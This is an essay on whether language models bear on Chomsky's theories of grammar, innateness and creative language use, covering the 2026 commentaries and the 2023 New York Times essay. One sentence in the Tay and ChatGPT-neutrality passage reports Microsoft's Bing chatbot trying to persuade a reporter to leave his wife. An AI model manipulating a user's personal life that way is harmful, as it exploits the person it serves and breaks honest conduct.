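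Katzir takes such gaps as evidence of innate limits. Piantadosi replies that others have derived conservativity from more general principles. He adds that children can learn mirror-image sequences, and that monkeys can too, with difficulty. He calls the step from these patterns to innate grammar "an Olympic triple jump over a contested set of hypotheses". His alternatives show that innate grammar is not the only possible explanation, but they don't refute it.

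Critics have objected that language models also learn impossible languages. Piantadosi replied in 2023 that critics should first find out how much data the models need to learn possible and impossible languages. Researchers have since compared the two, with conflicting results.

### Proxies and proofs of possibility

Later authors have mostly defended weaker claims. Katzir himself, with Imry Ziv, Nur Lan and Emmanuel Chemla, proposed in 2025 that a language model could stand in for a theory nobody has written yet, in which the learner has no bias specific to language but is otherwise more like a person. If the model learns parasitic gaps from about as many words as a child hears, the theory's learner may be able to as well. The model need not resemble the mind closely for this purpose, but it must succeed or fail for reasons that the theory shares.

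The psychologist Ben Ambridge, in a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, calls language models an "existence proof" that a learner can acquire grammar without starting from abstract rules and categories. Critics of his theory of child language had long demanded such a system. He says he would uninvent the models if he could, but he thinks they show that this kind of learning is possible and that the remaining question is how it happens.

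Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman concluded in 2022 that a model's successes are more informative than its failures, because one success shows that some network can do the task, while a failure may be due to one design. Kodner and colleagues believe the reverse, because a success may come from a shortcut, while a failure at least shows that this particular model doesn't learn as people do. Each side is right about a different question, since successes on a sound test show what is learnable in principle and failures help to identify how people learn. Piantadosi's conclusion about children needs both kinds of evidence.

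### Language models as model systems

Futrell and Mahowald reject both Piantadosi's dismissal of linguistic theory and the view that language models are irrelevant to it. They want the models to serve as more than proofs of possibility, and describe them as model systems that researchers can study to learn about human language, as biologists study mice to learn about human disease.

They cite vision as a precedent. In 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered that cells early in the visual system respond to edges. In 2012, engineers built AlexNet, a network for classifying photographs. Two years later, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that such networks develop edge detectors in their early layers and that their later layers correspond to later stages of vision in primates, although nobody had designed them to match the brain.

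To explain such matches, Futrell and Mahowald use what Rosa Cao and Yamins call the Contravariance Principle. An easy problem, such as sorting a list of numbers, has many solutions, but a hard problem that imposes many demands at once has few, so two systems that solve it are likely to do so in similar ways. In terms of the calculation above, Futrell and Mahowald think a learner unlike people would rarely become fluent.

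They still consider linguistic structure real. They borrow an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which aliens predict people's movements perfectly by tracking every atom. The aliens would miss something true and useful, that a person is walking to a café because she wants coffee. Likewise, someone who traced every number in a network without the notion of a grammatical subject would miss what makes its choice of verbs predictable. This is a good reason to keep linguistic theory even if children learn all linguistic structure from data. It also means that showing that a structure is real does not show that it is innate.

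### Marr's three levels

In 1982, the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The computational level is what the system works out and why. The algorithmic level is how it does so, including the steps it takes and how it represents information. The implementation level is the physical machinery that carries out the steps.

Two programs can be identical at the computational level and different at the algorithmic level. For example, two programs might both find the 20th Fibonacci number, in the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, where each number after the first two is the sum of the previous two. One works upwards and keeps the last two results, which takes 18 additions. The other works out the 19th and 18th numbers separately, and each of those in the same way, which takes 6,764. Either program could run on a chip or be worked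 through on paper. An observer could not tell them apart from their answers alone, but could by timing them.

In *Are Language Models Models?*, a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, Resnik (2026) argues that language models are poor models of people at every level. The implementation level is the simplest case, because engineers trying to make networks work better gave up on matching the brain's biology.

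At the algorithmic level, Resnik rejects the expectation that systems facing the same hard problem will converge on the same solution. Sharks and dolphins both hunt prey in the sea, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Language is also less of a single problem than object recognition, because it divides into very distinct problems. Biologists study tumours in mice because they already know that mice and humans share cancer genes, whereas researchers who study language models to discover a mechanism shared with humans would have to assume that it exists.

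He imagines two aliens who read nearly everything ever written and become brilliant conversationalists within a year, and he sees no reason to expect that their brains would work like ours. The example is a persuasive reason not to assume similarity in advance, but researchers can also check for it. Futrell and Mahowald cite work in which a strategy found inside a network led to a correct new prediction about human performance. Such a result is evidence that the network and people share a mechanism for that task, but other tasks need their own evidence.

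At the computational level, Resnik accuses admirers of language models of sharing Chomsky's "physics envy", because both look for one elegant principle behind many different phenomena. He writes that evolution modifies existing structures and does not redesign from the bottom up. So even a successful general theory would need a biologically plausible account of how specialised parts of the brain carry it out in real time.

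Resnik would keep language models as tools. For instance, psychologists can use them to estimate how predictable a word is, then test whether unpredictable words slow readers down. The estimates have to be good, but the model doesn't have to read as people do. This is probably the least controversial use of language models in the study of the mind.

### The 2026 discussion

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Futrell and Mahowald's article in July 2026 with 25 commentaries from other researchers. Some rejected the article's middle ground. Bolhuis and colleagues called language models useless for linguistics, and Bowers and Mitchell argued that the models' success with impossible languages falsifies them as models of people.

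Criticism also came from linguists whose views the article was meant to support. Futrell and Mahowald had said that language models strengthen usage-based theories, which hold that people build grammar from patterns in the language they encounter. Bastian Bunzeck and colleagues, who defend such theories, reply that use means acting in a social world, which a text model does not do. They cite a 2019 comparison of Finnish and Polish children with a computational model. The children heard verb forms for "you" very often, but they learned the forms for "I" earlier and more accurately. The model followed the frequencies, whereas what the children wanted to talk about affected what they learned.

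Bjarki Ármannsson and colleagues object that the evidence is mostly about English. They tested a common pattern of gender agreement in Icelandic. Native speakers accepted 99% of the correct sentences and 0.3% of the incorrect ones. The best language model available in 2024 was 57% accurate, and almost all the others did worse than chance. They estimate that children master the pattern from no more than 20 million words, while the largest Icelandic text collection online has about 2.6 billion. Newer models may do better, but the result is a reason not to draw conclusions about language in general from English, the language with the most training text.

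Jennifer Culbertson, Simon Kirby and Kenny Smith accept that the models show linguistic input can be enough to learn a grammar, but deny that this explains why languages are as they are. In Kirby's experiments, invented languages became too simple to be useful when people only had to learn them. The three report that structure emerges only when people also have to communicate. A model trained to predict text may produce well-structured sentences because the people who wrote the text had something to say. Marianne de Heer Kloots and colleagues add that text leaves out much of spoken language, such as the intonation that shows whether "Do you like coffee or tea?" is a request to choose or a yes-or-no question. They recommend studying networks trained on audio.

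Luca Capone and Alessandro Lenci argue that linguists should develop theories independently and use language models to test them, rather than derive theories from the workings of the models, as Futrell and Mahowald propose. They point out that researchers cannot look for a grammatical subject inside a network without first defining what a subject is. Futrell and Mahowald's leading example supports this point. They imagine finding a unit in a network that detects c-command, a relation between positions in a sentence's tree, but anyone who recognised such a unit would have learned about c-command from linguists.

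## The 2023 New York Times essay

In an essay published in the New York Times on 8 March 2023, Chomsky and two colleagues argued that human minds do several things that programs like ChatGPT cannot. They said that people explain events as well as predict them, grasp sentence structure that word patterns hide, know what could not be the case, and take moral positions. This claim was broader than those of the 2026 commentators, who mostly argued about what linguists can learn from language models. The only conversation with ChatGPT in the essay is about morality. On the other three points, they argued from how such programs work and reported no tests.

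### Why the apple falls

Chomsky and colleagues first give the example of someone letting go of an apple. "The apple falls" describes what happens, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" predicts it. An explanation adds that any such object would fall, and gives a cause, such as gravity or the curvature of space-time. It also implies that the apple would not have fallen without that cause. They argue that machine learning only describes and predicts, and they call its predictions about physical bodies "pseudoscience", even when successful, if no explanation comes with them.

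The difference matters because an explanation covers cases that nobody has observed. Someone who has only noticed that dropped things fall would expect an apple released in an orbiting space station to drop to the floor, but someone who knows why apples fall can work out that the apple and the station are falling together, so the apple floats. A fair test would therefore change the cause and check whether the program's answers change correctly, preferably in situations too unusual for its training text to cover. The transformer trained on planetary orbits failed such a test, predicting planets' positions well but the forces on them badly. However, it was trained only on orbits, while ChatGPT's training text discusses gravity at length.

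The essay also quotes the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that scientists look for "powerful and highly improbable theories". Popper meant that a good theory rules out a lot. "It will rain tomorrow" is less probable than "It will rain tomorrow or it won't", but more informative. Chomsky and colleagues seem to infer that probabilistic programs cannot produce bold theories. This inference confuses the probability of a theory with the probability of a word in a particular text, which is what a language model estimates. After "According to Einstein, mass bends", the word "space-time" is very probable, however improbable the theory is in Popper's sense.

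The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied within days in *The False Promise of Chomskyism*. He disclosed that he was on leave from the University of Texas to work at OpenAI, and said that nobody there had asked for the post or seen it beforehand. One reader commented that ChatGPT's output only seems to come from a system that can interpret, learn and explain. Aaronson answered that, in that sense, language models only seem to write working code for millions of programmers. That is a good answer for code, because code that runs is working code whatever produced it. It is less good for explanations, since a student can recite one without being able to use it. But such a student will usually fail on a new problem, so the difference still shows in behaviour.

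### What could not be the case

Chomsky and colleagues hold that explaining something requires knowing what is not the case and what could not be. They say that ChatGPT cannot distinguish the possible from the impossible. Besides their claim about impossible languages, they argue that machine learning systems can learn both that the earth is flat and that it is round. Aaronson asked how it could be otherwise, since a system given false data will learn false things. People brought up on false beliefs do the same. The essay's answer is that people also criticise and correct their beliefs, so the useful test is whether a program can work out for itself that something is impossible.

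ChatGPT could already produce sentences about what might happen. In the essay's conversation about Mars, it warned that changing the planet's atmosphere might make it dangerous to living things. This is weak evidence that it could reason about possibilities, because its training text probably contained many such warnings.

There is much stronger evidence from 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Computers had already found trillions of zeros on the line, which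 is excellent evidence for predicting where the next one will be, but a proof has to show that no other exceptions could exist.

The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed it with computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude had no earlier proof to copy, so the result refutes the idea that a system built on a language model cannot reach a new and correct conclusion about what is impossible. It also counts against the essay's claim that the predictions of machine learning systems "will always be superficial and dubious".

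The proof does not show that a program can do such work alone. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof does not show that learning to predict text is enough either, because developers now also train models by rewarding correct solutions, and Lean rejects faulty steps. Some of the error correction that the essay describes as typical of human thought can therefore come from outside the model.

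A mathematical proof is not a causal explanation, since nothing pushes the zeros onto the line as gravity pulls the apple down. A proof can also establish a result without giving anyone much insight, a little like Norvig's table of handshakes. This one seems to offer more insight, because the argument also covers a more general hypothesis about a family of related functions, and a 76,000-line version that is easier for people to study appeared five days later. But the proof does not explain how a child learns grammar, however much insight mathematicians get from it.

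### "John is too stubborn to talk to"

In "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill", John is the one who would do the talking. Without "Bill", the sentence becomes "John is too stubborn to talk to", and John is the one nobody can talk to. Removing an object doesn't usually have this effect. "John ate" just leaves open what John ate. Chomsky and colleagues suggested that a program might, by analogy with "John ate", interpret the shortened sentence to mean that John is too stubborn to talk to someone or other.

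Linguists explain the correct reading of "John is too stubborn to talk to" with a gap after the final "to", like the one in "Who did you talk to?" "John" fills the gap, so John is the person being talked to. The talker must be someone else, because if it were John, English would use "himself". No word in the sentence marks the gap or identifies the talker, so the sentence is a good example of structure that a learner cannot get from the words alone.

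Chomsky and his co-authors did not report trying the sentence on ChatGPT, which Aaronson found bizarre. He wrote that when he tried it, ChatGPT seemed to decide correctly from the context whether the words were a complete sentence or a fragment. He gave no transcript, and one informal trial by an OpenAI employee is weak evidence, though it is more than the essay offered.

The essay's example, "John is too stubborn to talk to", is now so well known that a model's correct answer to it would prove little. A better test would measure surprisal on many new sentences, such as "The coach is too angry to reason with". A model that has learned the structure should assign lower surprisal to the continuation "so the players avoid him" than to "so he avoids the players". Adding "the players" after "with" should reverse the preference.

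Researchers have tested a closely related construction, as in "Syntax is easy to ignore", where "syntax" is also understood as the object of "ignore", leaving a gap after the verb. In a commentary published with the article by Futrell and Mahowald, Jeffrey Lidz and Katherine Howitt describe a 2024 experiment in which Howitt and others gave a language model extra training on sentences such as "It was syntax that the humans needed". The model learned where gaps are forbidden in sentences of that type, but lost its sensitivity to the same restrictions in sentences like "Syntax is easy to ignore". Linguists attribute both constructions to the same kind of link between a phrase and its gap, so learning about one should have helped with the other. In 2025, Sasha Boguraev, Christopher Potts and Kyle Mahowald found shared structure in how models handle several gap constructions, but Lidz and Howitt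 think this depends on how similar those constructions look.

Recent models do much better on average. GPT-5.4 did well on every part of POSH-BENCH, including islands. Lupyan reports that GPT-5 could write grammatical nonsense as well as adults could, such as "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins". Raters found the two sets of sentences about equally meaningless and could not reliably tell which came from the model, though the experiment was informal. Elliot Murphy and colleagues respond by citing failures, such as language models accepting "Eight eighteen resigned seventeen this eight twenty-one any ten warning" as grammatical. These results are consistent with models having learned a great deal of structure while still making errors few people would make. They do not support the idea that such programs only make analogies between strings.

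### The morality of terraforming Mars

Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to terraform Mars so that people could live there. ChatGPT summarised the arguments on both sides. When he asked for its own view, it replied that it had none, and later that it had no moral beliefs. Chomsky and colleagues compared this to "the banality of evil", Hannah Arendt's phrase about the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, who said he had only followed orders.

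They think such programs cannot balance creativity with constraint. Microsoft's chatbot Tay had few constraints, and in 2016 it began posting racist and misogynistic messages after internet users fed it offensive material. ChatGPT, by contrast, took no position on anything controversial. In their view, moral thought means limiting what one might say by principles and also criticising those principles.

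ChatGPT's neutrality is poor evidence that it couldn't take a position, because the essay says that its programmers had restricted it. According to Aaronson, OpenAI chose to impose this neutrality through reinforcement learning because ChatGPT is a consumer product and people would complain much more loudly if it took sides. Bove (2023), in *Iconic leftist intellectual Noam Chomsky says chatbots are ‘marvels of machine learning’*, thought such restraint was probably for the best. A month earlier, Microsoft's Bing chatbot had tried to persuade a reporter to leave his wife.

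The comparison with Eichmann is also odd. If the program cannot think morally, as Chomsky and colleagues believe, its statement that it had no moral beliefs was accurate. Eichmann's excuse was bad because he could have judged his orders and refused them. Any blame for ChatGPT's answers would have to fall on the people who designed it, as its output also stated.

One could test a model's moral reasoning by asking it to defend a principle, giving it cases where the principle has unwelcome consequences, and checking whether it revises the principle or contradicts itself. Developers no longer aim only for neutrality. In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution*, a document used in training. It mostly gives the model reasons for acting in certain ways instead of a list of rules, and it ranks ethics above helpfulness. So a developer can train a model to apply and discuss moral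 principles, but good answers alone would not show whether the model holds them as a person does.

### Speech without a cause

The essay draws on an older idea of Chomsky's, the creative aspect of language use. *Creative Minds Like Ours* (Carchidi, 2024), a defence of Chomsky in the journal Biolinguistics, traces the idea to Descartes. In the *Discourse on Method* (1637), Descartes asked how one could tell a person from a machine that looked like one. He accepted that a machine could utter words, even in response to something that affected its organs. But he thought it could never arrange words in varied ways to reply suitably to whatever anyone said to it, which even the dullest people can do. Since he believed that nature otherwise works by physical contact between parts, he took this ability as a sign of a mind. His follower Géraud de Cordemoy added in 1668 that a speaker with a mind would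 give a listener new ideas that were still relevant to what the listener had been thinking.

In *Cartesian Linguistics* (1966), Chomsky drew three features of ordinary speech from these writings:

- **It is unbounded.** Speakers can produce and understand an unlimited number of new sentences.
- **It is free of stimuli.** The surroundings may prompt a remark but do not cause it.
- **It is appropriate.** Other people recognise a remark as fitting the situation, and it evokes thoughts in them that correspond to the speaker's.

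Speech is creative in Chomsky's sense only if it is unbounded, not determined by the speaker's surroundings, and appropriate to the situation. A smoke alarm's signal is appropriate, but it is always the same and is caused by smoke. A program that strings random words together produces unbounded output that its surroundings don't determine, but the output almost never fits the situation.

In his 1959 review of a book by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, Chomsky had argued that stimuli do not control speech. Skinner explained speech as a set of responses to stimuli that control it. Someone who sees a red chair might say "red" or "chair". Skinner could attribute the first remark to the redness and the second to the chair, but only after hearing the remark. Chomsky concluded that a stimulus identified in this way cannot be used to predict what someone will say.

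### Problems and mysteries

Descartes could not explain how a finite brain could produce unlimited sentences. In the 1930s, Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and Emil Post showed that a finite set of rules can generate infinitely many results. This allowed Chomsky to divide Descartes's question in two. Linguists could study the system that generates sentences and leave aside how people choose what to say with it, which in his view "remains a mystery".

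Chomsky used "mystery" in the sense he gave it in 1980, when he distinguished problems, where human thought can make progress, from mysteries, which may lie permanently beyond it. Scientists explain events by showing that something determines them or that they occur by chance. A remark that fits the situation is not random, but Chomsky thinks nothing determines it either, so neither kind of explanation applies.

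Chomsky also argues that human intelligence must have limits because it is a biological capacity like any other. Wang and Ma quote his 1988 statement that the capacities that make a creature good at some tasks will make it fail at others. He has often compared people to rats, which can learn many mazes but not one that requires turning at every prime-numbered fork. This resembles his argument that universal grammar excludes some languages.

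Some questions are plausibly beyond us, but that is no reason to think this is one of them, since an unsolved problem can look like a permanent mystery for a long time. Chomsky's argument against Skinner also does not show that remarks are "uncaused". If nobody can predict a remark from the speaker's surroundings, the surroundings do not determine it, but the speaker's memories, aims and brain state still might. Similarly, the position and the program together determine a chess program's next move, even though the opponent's last move alone does not.

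### Soul and biology

Norvig thinks there is something mystical in Chomsky's view. In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, he quotes a 1991 text in which Chomsky discusses Plato's idea that the soul remembers its knowledge from an earlier existence. Chomsky rephrases this in modern terms as the claim that the basic properties of our cognitive systems are innate, part of the human biological endowment. In Norvig's view, Chomsky keeps the mystical answer and only changes "soul" to "biological endowment". Norvig also compares Plato's perfect horse with the now-extinct horses painted in the cave at Lascaux. Species change, so there is no eternal horse, and he thinks languages are also products of history and accident.

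Norvig's objection to eternal forms has some force against the idea that a few fixed settings describe every language. But a biological endowment differs from a soul because it has to develop from genes, reside in the brain and have evolved, and researchers can look for evidence of all three. Norvig himself writes that nobody doubts that humans have unique innate abilities for understanding language. His criticism applies better to the creative aspect of language use, which Chomsky does say may never be explained.

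Wang and Ma make a related objection, drawing on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who mocked Descartes's idea of the mind as a "ghost in the machine" and held that intelligence lies in what people do. They apply his argument to Chomsky's "language organ". But Ryle was attacking the idea of a mind separate from the body, and Chomsky regards the language organ as part of the body. Their criticism is stronger when they ask what evidence there is for the language organ.

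### Competence without performance

All the evidence for competence, or what speakers know, comes from performance, which includes what they say, accept and misunderstand. Wang and Ma compare the distinction between competence and performance to one that Quine attacked in 1951, between statements that are true by meaning alone and statements that are true because of how the world is. Quine called that distinction a dogma that lacked empirical support, and Wang and Ma think the line between the language faculty and its use is equally unsupported.

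Quine made a more direct criticism in his 1970 essay on linguistic theory. Two grammars can generate exactly the same sentences even if one divides "the old dog" into "the" and "old dog" and the other divides it into "the old" and "dog". A speaker's behaviour fits both, so Quine asked what it could mean to say that the speaker unconsciously follows one and not the other.

One answer is that two grammars can generate the same sentences but predict different experimental results. People who had to shorten sentences after a single example tended to delete whole phrases, which favours the grammar that has those phrases. Their deletions are still performance, but they are evidence about the competence behind it. Futrell and Mahowald similarly argue that enough data on performance can reveal an underlying structure in a brain or a network. In a commentary on their article, the philosopher Raphaël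 Millière adds that researchers can change a network's internal states and check whether its output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. He thinks this makes it possible to separate competence from performance in machines as well as people.

Quine's criticism therefore shows that a linguist who claims that speakers have one grammar and not another needs evidence beyond the list of sentences they accept, but it does not show that competence is an empty notion.

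### Can a language model speak creatively?

Carchidi argues that language models have none of the three features in the sense that matters. They are not free of stimuli, because they always produce an output when given an input, usually a likely continuation, and they don't stay silent or start a conversation unless someone has instructed them to. Picking a less likely word at random does not make them freer. He accepts that the models are unbounded in a weak sense, since even GPT-2 produced new sentence structures, but doubts that they use their sentences to express thoughts. He also argues that their replies are appropriate only because developers train them on human ratings to satisfy users, whereas a remark can be appropriate without serving such a goal.

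Chomsky does not think that passing Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation, would change this. He argues that the machine has no choice but to take part, so it is under the control of stimuli throughout. Lupyan, by contrast, thinks that a model that can pass the test has learned to use language, and that if it doesn't conform to a linguistic theory, the theory is wrong.

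Carchidi's strongest point is about initiative. Programs built on language models can now work on a task for hours and choose their own steps, but a person normally sets the task. However, his comparison is uneven because engineers know what determines the output of a model they built, while nobody can trace a person's remark back through the brain. If neuroscientists could do that, human speech would fail his test too. He admits that looking for creativity in machines that people build and prompt is "nearly self-defeating", which makes it hard to say what a machine would have to do to pass.

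One of the commentaries published with Futrell and Mahowald's article in July 2026 draws the opposite conclusion from the same three features. It argues that language models weaken the case that creative language use is a mystery, because they write fluently, respond appropriately to new situations, and provide concrete hypotheses about the mechanisms involved. It calls them the first viable scientific models of creative language use and calls for research into how such creativity works. The line of verse that Claude wrote towards a rhyme is a small example, since it fitted the poem and researchers could identify part of its cause.

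Language models' ability to give varied and suitable replies is a good answer to Descartes, who thought no machine could do so. It is a weaker answer to Chomsky, because it doesn't explain why a person speaks at all or says one suitable thing rather than another, or show that people produce their replies in the same way. Resnik (2026) would object to the word "models" here, since he thinks treating language models as more than tools adds to the hype about them.

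### Three meanings of "special"

When Chomsky and his allies call human language special, they may mean that it is unique to humans, that it depends on something specific to language, or that no machine could have it. These claims are independent. For example, humans are the only animals that cook, but cooking isn't specific to language, and a machine can do it.

The least controversial claim is that humans are the only living things with language. Lupyan thinks this uniqueness no longer holds once machines count. He recalls Terry Bisson's short story *Bears Discover Fire*, in which bears learn to keep fires going through the winter. An observer could insist that it is not real fire, or accept having been wrong about bears or about what controlling fire requires.

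Only humans have the ability, but this does not show that part of it is specific to language. According to Carchidi, the linguist Mark Baker reasons that if creative language use came from general abilities, other animals would show it in their purposeful behaviour, and they do not. But humans may have general abilities that other animals lack, such as better planning or a better grasp of what others are thinking. Studies of children, including the deaf children who created a language, are more relevant, but they leave the question open.

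Chomsky's own theory counts against the claim that no machine could have a grammar. In a 2020 paper, he and Watumull described the language faculty as a "neurobiological Turing machine", and an ordinary computer with enough memory can compute anything a Turing machine can. The essay also objects to machine learning, not to machines in general. Carchidi says creative language use could in principle arise in silicon, but he expects it to need a very different design, with separate modules, and doubts that computation alone would be enough.

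Baker goes further and suspects that no computer program can judge whether a remark is appropriate. That requires finding the best interpretation of an open-ended situation, which he thinks is probably beyond computation. He wrote this in 2007, when no program could hold a sensible conversation on whatever subject a person chose. Programs now can, and Chomsky had defined an appropriate reply roughly as one that people find fitting, so Baker's argument works only if "appropriate" means more than that.
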